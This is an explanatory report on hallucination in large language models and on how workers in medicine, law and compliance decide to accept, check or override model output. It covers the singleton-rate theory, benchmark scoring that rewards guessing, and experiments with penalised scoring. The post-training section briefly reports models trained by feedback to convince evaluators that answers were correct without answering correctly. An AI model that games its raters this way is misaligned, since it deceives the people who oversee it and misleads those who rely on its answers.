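# AI hallucination in high-stakes work: why it persists, how often it happens, and how workers decide when to trust or override a model

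## What hallucination is and what a worker must decide

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one piece at a time, each time choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them at work to draft legal briefs, summarise patient records and prepare documents for regulators. Most of the output is fluent and much of it is correct, but some is false, and the false parts read just like the rest. This failure is usually called hallucination, which means that a model presents as fact a plausible statement that is false or has no support in the source the user supplied.

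On 11 November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular models what the letters PGGB stand for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5 answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and added that it trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none searched the web, asked for context or declined to answer. A reader would take a detail like the stock exchange listing as a sign that somebody had looked the matter up.

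### How a language model produces text

Developers build a model in stages. In the first, pretraining, they feed it billions or trillions of examples of text, a process that takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a training text it assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, so that the token that really did come next gets a higher probability. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these single steps:

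p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". Nothing in the formula refers to truth. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the training text has no labels marking sentences as true or false. Pretraining therefore teaches a model what text tends to look like. Models learn spelling almost perfectly because its patterns recur everywhere. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday this way, since birthdays follow no pattern, but it can still produce a date in the right format.

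To answer a question, the program computes a probability for each possible next token, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The choice is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. When OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, the chatbot gave three different titles, all wrong.

The second stage is post-training. Developers train the model further on chosen examples, then reward it for outputs that people rate highly or, in mathematics and programming, for outputs that a computer can verify. This makes models more useful and reduces hallucination but does not eliminate it. Ratings are an imperfect guide to truth. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which feedback made models better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but not at answering correctly.

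Finally, developers combine the model with other software. Retrieval searches the web or a company's own files and gives the model the documents it finds, so that the model answers from them, often with citations. This can supply facts that were missing from training, but the model can also make a new kind of error by misstating a document. An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a browser or a database and building on its own earlier results. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes working "with little to no human oversight" in its definition of agents. Unlike a model that only answers in a chat window, an agent may act on its own false statement before anyone reads it.

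### Errors, omissions and abstentions

Two surveys, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), divide hallucinations into failures of factuality, where the output contradicts real-world facts, and failures of faithfulness, where it contradicts a supplied document or adds information that isn't in it.

A hypothetical drug label shows the difference between factual and unfaithful errors. Suppose the label for a blood pressure tablet sets a maximum dose of 40 mg a day, or 20 mg for patients with severe kidney disease. If a nurse asks a chatbot for the maximum dose without supplying the label and it answers 80 mg, it has made a factual error. If the nurse then pastes in the label and the chatbot's summary says that patients with kidney disease need no change of dose, the summary is unfaithful because it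 contradicts the label. A line saying that the tablet is safe with alcohol would also be unfaithful if the label doesn't mention alcohol, even if the claim is true.

The two kinds of error call for different checks. Comparing the summary with the label catches only errors of faithfulness. If the label misprints 40 mg as 400 mg, a faithful summary will repeat the mistake, and someone has to consult a second source to find it.

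An omission is a needed fact or requirement that the output leaves out. Suppose a third summary gives both doses correctly but never mentions pregnancy. Every sentence in it is true and supported by the label, so a reviewer who checks the summary line by line will pass it. To find the gap, the reviewer has to go through the label and check what the summary leaves out. Some authors count such cases as hallucinations. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a paper on regulation, has a category of "oversimplified hallucination" for answers that are clear but incomplete. Counting omissions separately is useful because a test built to find false statements will miss them.

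Abstention is a model's declining to answer, or saying that it does not know. It matters a good deal for measurement. OpenAI compared two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini (older) | 1% | 24% | 75% |

The older model gave slightly more right answers than the newer one, but nearly three times as many wrong ones. A "hallucination rate" also means little unless the reader knows which questions it covers. The newer model answered 48 of every 100 questions and got 26 wrong, which is 26% of all questions but 54% of those it answered.

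Research on hallucination has often failed to separate false answers from admissions of doubt. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reviewed the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five leading conferences from 2021 to 2025 and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the first authors. Twenty-three thought hallucination should be kept separate from expressed uncertainty, but only four reported having done so in their own work. The survey is small, but its results are consistent with the review. The distinction matters to workers because a confident falsehood, unlike "I'm not sure", doesn't prompt them to check.

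### A disputed word

Many researchers dislike the word "hallucination" because in psychiatry it means a sensory experience with no external stimulus, and a language model has no senses. In *Hallucination or Confabulation?* (2023), Smith, Greaves and Panch prefer "confabulation", the psychiatric term for a false account that its teller does not recognise as false, common in dementia and after some brain injuries. This term describes the mechanism better, because the patient fills a gap with material that fits, drawing on existing knowledge and context, and does not intend to deceive. They concede that fewer people understand it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology also uses "confabulation" in the generative AI volume of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), where it covers confidently presented false content and output that diverges from the user's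 input.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists "AI mirage" and "bullshit" as other alternatives to "hallucination". Mills and Angell propose "AI mirage", which places the illusion in the user instead of the machine. Hicks, Humphries and Slater use "bullshit" in the philosophical sense of talk without concern for truth. These terms are favored partly because "hallucination" makes a program sound like a person. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) reports a reply by Gunkel and Coghlan, who observe that "bullshit" does this too. They see no harm in metaphor as such, and find "hallucination" and "confabulation" more apt than "bullshit". "Confabulation" is as much a metaphor as "hallucination", since it is a diagnosis made on human patients.

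A more serious difficulty is that "confabulation" has narrower technical meanings that conflict. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) uses it for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used to pick tokens. In its example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right variant of a protein, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. Kim and colleagues use the same word for nearly the opposite case, a question that the model gets wrong under every rephrasing, instruction and sampling setting they try. They use "semantic illusions" for errors that the model sometimes corrects under those variations, and by their test the sotorasib error would be a semantic illusion.

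The underlying distinction is more useful to a worker than either label. Asking the question again may reveal an error that varies from run to run, but an error that comes back the same each time will look like confirmation, and only an outside source will expose it. "Hallucination" remains the common term for both, and Kim and colleagues keep it in that sense.

### Accept, check or override

A person who receives an answer from a model can accept it, check it or override it. Accepting means using the answer as it stands. Checking means comparing it with something else, such as the original document, a calculation or a colleague's opinion. Overriding means rejecting the answer or changing it. Checking takes time, and the person must still accept or override the answer afterwards. A lawyer who reads every cited case in full may spend as much time as the model saved.

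| | The model's answer is right | The model's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person accepts it | Correct use | Overreliance |
| The person overrides it | Underreliance | Correct override |

Overreliance is accepting wrong output, as when the nurse gives 80 mg of the invented tablet. Underreliance is rejecting correct output, as when a pharmacist dismisses an accurate warning about two drugs because the last three warnings were false. NIST treats both as risks, and notes that experts who are needlessly averse to these systems deprive themselves and others of the benefits. Underreliance is much harder to see from outside because people rarely report good advice that a colleague ignored, whereas acting on a wrong answer may lead to a complaint or a lawsuit.

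Automation bias leads people to rely too heavily on a machine. They follow its advice without adequate checking, or miss problems it does not flag. For example, a reviewer who relies on a model to list the problems in a contract may stop looking for others. Fluent output makes this worse. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (2026), a review of the medical literature, concludes that users may accept credible-sounding output uncritically, above all when they lack the expertise or time to verify it. People often turn to a model in those circumstances.

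Overreliance (accepting wrong answers) and underreliance (rejecting right ones) need to be measured together, because a worker could avoid the first by rejecting every answer and the second by accepting every answer. The aim is calibrated reliance, which means relying on the model more where it is right and less where it is wrong. To do this, a worker needs a way to judge whether an answer is right before the outcome is known, and the answer's wording is a poor guide.

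### What makes work high-stakes

How much harm an error does depends on the setting. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented acronym with an invented capacity limit for an elevator. Errors in medicine, law, drug development and regulatory compliance are closer to the elevator example. According to Bengio and colleagues, failures of general-purpose AI have already led to medical misdiagnoses, mistakes in legal briefs and financial losses. They also found in February 2026 that hallucinations had generally become less likely, but that no combination of methods yet ensured the reliability critical domains require.

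Errors in these fields also tend to surface late. A programmer who pastes in faulty code often learns of it within seconds, when the program fails to run. A wrong storage temperature in a drug application can go unnoticed until an inspector finds it or a batch spoils, and by then people may have copied it into other documents.

Models also make more errors on facts that are rare in their training text. They rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, but they are much weaker on details that appear once or not at all. Professional work is full of such details, like the wording of one clause, the shelf life of one product, or the holding of a minor court. Workers are also less likely to remember facts that few texts record and take longer to look them up, so the model is least dependable where its answers are hardest to check.

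Lastly, a lawyer must sign the brief and a doctor must sign the prescription, and the model can't take responsibility for either. Engineers use the term "human in the loop" when a person reviews and approves each action before the system carries it out. How much protection this gives depends on how many errors the reviewer finds, and that depends on people and working conditions as much as on the software.

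### Kinds of evidence

Theory derives the errors that must follow from assumptions about training and scoring. It can explain why a model is more likely to invent a birthday than misspell a word, but it cannot give the error rate of a product on sale. Experiments on models change one thing, such as the instructions or the penalty for a wrong answer, and record the effect. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, allow a fair comparison between models, though the questions may have little in common with everyday work. Expert audits are closer to everyday work because specialists grade output on tasks from their own field. Incident records, such as court rulings on invented citations, prove that errors got past people and had consequences, but they cannot be used to calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many uses went well.

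To study how workers respond to AI advice, researchers run controlled experiments in which they know which advice is wrong, often because they planted it. These experiments can measure overreliance and underreliance directly and test whether warnings or practice reduce them. However, participants know they are in a study and seldom have other work waiting. Workplace observation shows what people check and what they stop checking under ordinary pressure, but researchers usually lack an independent record of which answers were right. Review rules set out what courts, regulators and employers demand of the person who signs the work. Whether a worker can meet those demands in the time available depends partly on how often the model errs, how many of the errors a check will catch, and how long the check takes.

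## Theory: why models invent facts and why scoring keeps them guessing

Kalai and colleagues published the fullest theory of hallucination in *Nature* in 2026, after OpenAI released it as a preprint in September 2025. It shows mathematically that pretraining leads to errors on facts that follow no pattern, even when every sentence in the training text is true. It also examines the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher than one that answers that way. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which sells such models, but readers can check the proofs themselves.

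### Writing statements and sorting them

Kalai and colleagues begin with what they call the "is-it-valid" problem, in which a program has to separate valid statements from errors. This looks easier than writing. The program is given equal numbers of true statements from the training text and plausible errors picked at random. A misspelling such as "Greatings" is easy to classify, but if two statements give different dates for a stranger's birthday, nothing in them shows which is right.

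Any language model can do this sorting, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Statements with a probability above a chosen cut-off count as valid. According to the theorem, a model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in sorting.

In symbols, the plausible statements form a finite set with two parts, the valid statements V and the errors E. The training text follows a probability distribution p, which gives errors no probability at all. The model has its own distribution, p̂. The cut-off is 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Theorem 1 then holds for every model:

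err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a statement the model generates is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of the half-and-half mixture that the model sorts wrongly.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right.
- δ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the cut-off and the total that the training distribution gives to those same statements.

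The proof treats the statements above and below the cut-off separately. Above it, the only statements the model sorts wrongly are errors. Errors fill half of the mixture in equal shares, so each makes up 1/(2|E|) of it. The model generates each error above the cut-off with a probability greater than 1/|E|, which is more than twice its share of the mixture. So above the cut-off, the error rate in writing is at least double the error rate in sorting.

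Below the cut-off, only valid statements are sorted wrongly. Twice their share of the mixture equals the training distribution's total probability below the cut-off. The model's total for that region differs from this by at most δ. Valid statements account for very little of the model's total, at most |V|/|E|, because there are at most |V| of them and each gets a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must fall on errors. Adding the bounds for the two regions gives the theorem.

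The bound can be nearly exact. If the only fact in the world is one person's birthday, there is one valid date and there are 364 errors. A model that has learned nothing about this person gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as invalid. It misclassifies only the true date, which makes up half the mixture, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date lies above the cut-off, so δ is zero. The theorem then gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

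The term δ is a weak measure of calibration, the agreement between the probability a model gives an answer and how often such answers are right. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. A model can be calibrated without knowing the facts, as the single-birthday model shows. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because it favours changes that improve the model's predictions. If the model gave too much total probability to the statements above the cut-off, scaling those probabilities down would be such a change.

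A program that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, and neither does one that only copies sentences from its training text. Both are consistent with the theorem because they predict new text badly, which makes δ large and removes the lower bound on errors. The theorem therefore sets a meaningful lower bound only for models that have learned to predict text well in pretraining.

### The singleton rate

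To get a number from the theorem, we need to know how many facts the training text leaves out. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this kind of quantity, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. If we remove one training example at random, its fact is missing from the remaining examples exactly when it appeared only once. The share of examples whose fact appears only once is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next example contains a fact the model has never seen.

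Kalai and colleagues call a question a singleton if the training text answers it exactly once. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples. If eight of ten examples give Einstein's birthday and the other two each give a different stranger's, two of the three birthday questions are singletons, but the singleton rate is 20% because N counts examples rather than people.

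Theorem 3 covers facts with no pattern behind them, where each question has one correct answer, picked at random, and "I don't know" also counts as valid. With a probability of at least 99%, any training method yields a model for which

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and ln is the natural logarithm. The 2 stands for the two valid responses, the right answer and the abstention. Suppose that 20% of 100 million training examples about birthdays are singletons and that calibration is perfect:

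| Term | Calculation | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton rate | given | 20.000 |
| Few wrong answers | 2 ÷ 364 | −0.549 |
| Sampling error | (35 + 6 × 18.42) ÷ 10,000 | −1.455 |
| Miscalibration | δ = 0 | 0 |
| Floor on the error rate | | about 18.0 |

The square root is easy to lose when copying this formula, and dividing by N instead would make the sampling term vanish and raise the floor to 19.5%. The proof in the preprint confirms the root, because the error in Turing's estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. A smaller sample therefore lowers the floor. With one million examples it drops to 7.7%, and with ten thousand the formula gives no floor.

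The 18% is a share of all responses, including abstentions, when questions come up as often as they did in training. The theorem also shows that a perfectly calibrated model can keep its errors to at most about 20.1% of responses in this example, by memorising every answer it has seen and otherwise either abstaining as often as the training text does or picking a date at random. The lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve is therefore between 18.0% and 20.1%. Kalai and colleagues leave out the small terms when they write that 20% singletons imply errors on at least 20% of birthday facts.

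Cleaning the training text would not remove this floor, because the theorem already assumes that the text is free of errors. Adding examples of "I don't know" would not remove it either, because the theorem allows for them. But repetition helps. Most national capitals appear many times in the text, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the theorem sets no floor, which fits how rarely models get them wrong.

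### Why invented citations need another explanation

References to books and articles that don't exist are among the best-known hallucinations, but the singleton rate doesn't account for them. Authors want readers to find their work, so a title usually appears in many places, including a personal web page, a CV, several indexes and the reference lists of other publications. Few titles are therefore singletons, so the floor that the singleton rate sets on hallucinated references is close to zero.

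Kalai and colleagues attribute these errors to a poor model, one that fails to capture a fact or pattern although the data contain it. By the same reduction, if even the best model of a certain type misclassifies a large share of statements, every model of that type must generate errors at about twice that rate, less the same small corrections. Their example is the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two before it. Such a model has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of", because the earlier "she" or "he" falls outside the two words it uses. Given one sentence with "she" and one with "he", it gets at least half wrong, however much text it was trained on.

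Counting letters is a more recent case. DeepSeek's system splits DEEPSEEK into the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. Asked how many Ds the word contains, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, according to OpenAI's preprint. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, got the right answer, 1, to the same question by spelling the word letter by letter.

One suggested explanation for invented publications is that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would, even a database filled from the same training text. This is plausible but less precise than the account of birthdays, because it doesn't predict an error rate. The statistics of pretraining don't require a model to invent references, so looking up each title in a database is a reasonable remedy, though it confirms only that the work exists. The work's findings, or a court's ruling on a minor point,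 may appear in far fewer places than the title does, and the singleton rate may matter again for those details.

### Earlier work and experimental tests

Before the reduction, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved a version of the singleton bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. It applied to monofacts, their term for facts that appear exactly once in training. One example is a post reporting that someone had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. If half of such posts appear only once, a calibrated model should invent about half of those it writes. This version covered only text that a model generates without being asked a question, and it left out abstentions. The *Nature* paper adds both questions and abstentions.

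Miao and Kearns (2025) ran the main test of this idea in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They varied the monofact rate by changing how often each record was repeated. As that rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. This share stayed below the monofact rate, as the theory allows, because calibration worsened as monofacts became more common.

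Miao and Kearns then trained four small language models on 10,000 invented biographies and deliberately worsened their calibration. Late in training, they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times, which made the models overconfident about those people. This cut T5-Small's hallucinations by roughly 40% without reducing the accuracy it had reached by then. A copy trained without the repetition continued to improve in accuracy but kept its higher hallucination rate. In the two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots, late repetition increased hallucinations, while early repetition cut them by 8–10%.

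These results support the direction of the relationship the theory predicts more than its size. Miao and Kearns found that the strength of the relationship varied too much between models to treat the bound as an equation. The models were also tiny by current standards, and the biographies were synthetic. Kalai and Vempala were the paper's two reviewers, so the theory still needs an independent test at larger scale.

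### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Pretraining can explain where false answers come from, but developers spend much of post-training trying to remove them. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks to explain why so many survive. Nine of them mark each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

Under this scoring, a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. If a model's best guess has a probability c of being right, guessing earns c points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing scores better on average whenever c is above zero. For example, a model that guesses on 1,000 questions about unpublished birthdays will get about 3 right and 997 wrong, and it will rank above a model that answered none.

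A penalty for errors changes the calculation. Let a wrong answer cost L points while an abstention still earns 0. The average score from guessing is then

c × 1 − (1 − c) × L

This is above zero when c(1 + L) > L, that is, when c > L/(1 + L). The threshold rises quickly with the penalty, as the case of a model that is 60% sure shows:

| Penalty L | Answer only if more likely right than | Average score for a guess that is 60% likely to be right | Better choice at 60% |
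|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | Guess |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | Guess |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | Abstain |

(The preprint pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3, as does *Nature*.) Giving partial credit for abstaining has the same effect as a penalty. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points and a wrong answer earns nothing, the threshold is again 75%.

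For a worker, L is the harm done by acting on a wrong answer divided by the good done by a right one. If a wrong dose does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, a model should state a dose only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. Some entrance examinations in India already penalise wrong answers, and candidates know the penalty before they decide whether to guess. Kalai and colleagues propose doing the same for models by stating the penalty in the question, and they tried this on four models. They don't suggest one penalty for every purpose.

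The algebra is sound, but the claim that scoring keeps models guessing also requires that developers select models by these scores and that this selection shapes how the models behave. Kalai and colleagues show that Google and OpenAI report results on many of these benchmarks. They did not run the direct test, which would be to train otherwise identical models under different scoring rules and compare them. There is also some evidence that accuracy isn't the only pressure on developers. Hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, even though accuracy remained the usual headline figure. OpenAI also released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini. Scoring probably slows the decline of hallucination without preventing it.

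### Is hallucination inevitable?

Some researchers argue that no change in training or scoring could eliminate hallucination. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) treat a language model as a program that returns an answer to every question. They assume that each question has exactly one correct answer and count any other answer as a hallucination. Their proof uses the diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

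Imagine a list of all models and a list of all questions. The proof constructs a set of correct answers by going down the diagonal of the table and changing each entry it meets. With three models and three yes-or-no questions, it could look like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model B | no | **no** | yes |
| Model C | yes | yes | **no** |
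| Correct answer | no | yes | yes |

Model A is wrong on question 1, model B on question 2 and model C on question 3. The same construction works for an endless list, so every model on it gets at least one question wrong. If the correct answer to each question instead differs from the answers of all the models listed up to that point, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions. More training data or a larger model doesn't help, because the improved model is also on the list.

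The proof is correct, but it has little bearing on a nurse's question about a dose. It shows that for any list of models there is some set of correct answers that none of them can fully reproduce. It gives no reason to think that the facts of pharmacology or company law are such a set. Xu and colleagues also accept that their main theorem doesn't apply when a model receives information from outside its training examples, for instance from a database.

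A model can also decline to answer. OpenAI's preprint describes a program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, passes sums to a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". It would be easy to build and would never hallucinate. Xu and colleagues concede that a model which never answers never hallucinates, but maintain that any model which answers some questions outside its training data will be wrong under some set of correct answers. The disagreement is partly over what counts as a hallucination. Under Xu and colleagues' formal definition, a program that says "I don't know" when asked for the capital of France has failed to give the correct answer, though a lawyer would much rather have that reply than an invented case. Hallucination is unavoidable in their sense because a model can't answer every possible question correctly, but this leaves open how often it must state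 a falsehood.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, raise a different objection. They accept that a model may be wrong on infinitely many questions, but point out that the chance of meeting one of them can still be tiny. For example, there are infinitely many whole numbers above 20, but the chance of needing more than 20 tosses of a fair coin to get the first head is less than one in a million. They prove that enough correct training data can bring the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as one likes, whatever the correct answers are.

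Suzuki and colleagues' proof relies on a program that memorises every question and answer it has seen and returns a blank for anything else. To cover questions of 20 characters, the proof requires more examples than there are possible strings of that length, which is about 4 × 10²⁸ using only 26 letters and a space. They use the program only to show that when models hallucinate in practice, the cause is the data or the training method rather than the limits of computation.

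This is compatible with the singleton bound, because the memorising program succeeds by having already seen nearly every question that will come up. A model trained on real text reaches that point slowly, if at all. Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections of data, a constant share of the names and items appears exactly once, however large the collection grows. New documents bring new rare facts, and much professional work consists of dealing with new documents.

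### Breadth and validity

A model could avoid most errors by repeating a few well-established statements, but few people would find it useful. Several theorists have studied how far a model can produce new and varied statements without producing false ones. In the basic setting, a learner sees examples from an unknown language (any set of valid strings) and has to generate valid strings it has not seen. OpenAI's preprint summarises results by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either generate some invalid strings or fail to cover the full range of valid ones.

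*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies learners that may keep making errors indefinitely, as long as the error rate stays below a fixed limit. Some collections of languages that no learner could handle under the stricter rule then become manageable, and each increase in the limit adds more. The results show that requiring no errors at all restricts what a model can produce, but they concern abstract sets of strings, so they can't be used to set an acceptable error rate for a hospital.

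The same tension matters in research, where people want statements that nobody has made before. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) points out that a discovery, like a hallucination, is a statement absent from the training data. The paper assumes there is a frontier between known facts and arbitrary falsehoods, made up of candidate statements that the data make plausible but neither confirm nor rule out. If a share γ of what a model generates on this frontier is true, the model makes γ/(1 − γ) discoveries there for every hallucination. That is one discovery per hallucination at γ = 1/2, and one for every nine hallucinations at γ = 1/10.

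To test this, they trained two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, to propose chemical formulas with specified properties. They varied the share of singletons, which are training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once. They counted a discovery only when a model named the exact material in a test set that postdated its training data, so a different formula that also met the specification may have been counted as a failure. A larger share of singletons led to more discoveries in both models, and a second task, predicting edits to DNA sequences, showed the same pattern. On further materials from the same source as the training data, gpt-oss-20b also hallucinated more as the singleton share rose.

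Training on the same examples three or five times worsened calibration, and the link between singletons and discoveries disappeared. A method that reduces hallucination by making a model more certain of familiar facts may therefore also suppress useful new proposals. A chemist can tolerate many false candidates because experiments will rule them out. Someone summarising a drug label doesn't need new proposals, and can give them up in exchange for fewer false statements.

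### The cost of abstaining

Changing the benchmarks may not be enough, because customers may not want a model that keeps saying "I don't know". They may switch to a competitor that always answers, which would give vendors a commercial reason to let their models guess. People's ratings also guide post-training, and raters who mark down every abstention would teach models to guess regardless of what the leaderboards reward.

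There is little evidence for this objection. Kalai and colleagues observe that reducing hallucination often lowers accuracy, "which impedes adoption", but they mean developers adopting a technique, not customers choosing a product. WildBench, the one benchmark in their review that doesn't use right-or-wrong marking, gives the objection more support. It grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations can get 5 or 6. An abstention may therefore score lower than a partly false answer. That ranking reflects the judgement of the scale's designers, and it may suit casual requests better than medical ones.

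The penalty formula sets the value of an abstention at zero, which leaves out the time a worker spends going back to the file when the model doesn't answer. Little time is lost if the worker would have had to check the answer anyway, but if the answer would have been right and needed no check, the abstention wastes the time the model was supposed to save. A consumer chatbot and a tool for pharmacists therefore need different thresholds, and a vendor that sells the same model for both can't satisfy everyone with one setting.

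A model can also be cautious without refusing to answer. It can give a less specific answer, such as "sometime in autumn" instead of "30 September", or ask what the user means. These replies keep some of the value of an answer, but right-or-wrong marking usually gives them no credit either.

### Post-training, retrieval and omissions

The singleton floor applies to models straight after pretraining, which almost nobody uses at work. Post-training can weaken calibration because it no longer aims only to predict text. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions and found that it was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. In the birthday example, a δ of 18 percentage points lowers the floor to zero. This makes a lower error rate possible but doesn't guarantee one, because a model can be badly calibrated in this sense either by abstaining on every unfamiliar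 birthday or by confidently giving 1 January for everybody.

Retrieval also avoids the floor, by supplying facts that were rare or missing in training. The scoring argument still holds for a model with a search tool, because a guess still scores better than an abstention whenever the search finds nothing useful. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must make unfaithful errors, in which it misstates a document it has been given. If someone can detect such an error by comparing the answer with the document, a filter can remove it. Experiments have to measure how well existing filters do this.

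The theory barely covers omissions. It formally defines an error as a response that contains at least one falsehood, so a drug label summary that leaves out the pregnancy warning counts as valid. Penalties for false statements could even encourage such omissions, because a model can avoid a penalty by leaving out any detail it is unsure of. That is desirable when the question is about someone's birthday, but scoring for a safety document would also have to deduct points for each required item that is missing, and someone would first have to list those items.

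## Experiments on models: scoring, self-knowledge and the spread of errors

If wrong answers lose points, a model that abstains when unsure should outscore one that guesses. In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues tested this on four leading models: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. All four have since been succeeded by newer models. The researchers asked the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA and applied a simple remedy for hallucination. The model answers each question twice, independently, then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, the first answer stands; otherwise the reply becomes "I don't know".

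### Stating the penalty

The models received the question either alone or with a statement of how the answer would be marked, a condition that Kalai and colleagues call an open rubric. With a penalty of L = 1, a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1.

| Model | Accuracy, no remedy | Accuracy, with remedy | Score at stated L = 1, no remedy | Score at stated L = 1, with remedy |
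|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

For all four models, a developer would reject the remedy if they judged it by accuracy alone but adopt it if they used the penalised score.

The penalty causes this reversal even when the model isn't told how it will be scored. When the researchers applied L = 1 to answers given without mention of scoring, the remedy still raised Gemini's score from 0.43 to 0.52. Stating the penalty also makes models withhold more of their weak guesses. Without the remedy, stating it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok's from 0.02 to 0.22.

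The scores also reveal how many errors the remedy removed. At L = 1 the score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so subtracting it from the accuracy gives the share that were wrong. For the questions that didn't mention scoring, this works out as follows, to within a point or two:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
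| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

Per 100 questions, Gemini gave 10 fewer right answers and 19 fewer wrong ones. This is a net benefit if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. The threshold is even lower for the other three models.

At the higher penalties, L = 3 and L = 9, all four models scored below zero without the remedy, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. The instructions had told the models how much credit an abstention would earn, and in all but one case they abstained more as the penalty rose, but not by enough. A hospital therefore can't assume that a warning in the prompt about the harm a wrong dose could do will make a model cautious enough.

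Kalai and colleagues report that the remedy helps at every stated penalty, including zero. Since abstaining is pointless at zero, they instead had the model pick the better of its two answers, which raised accuracy by one or two points. They acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. The remedy also needs three calls to the model instead of one.

### Training models to abstain

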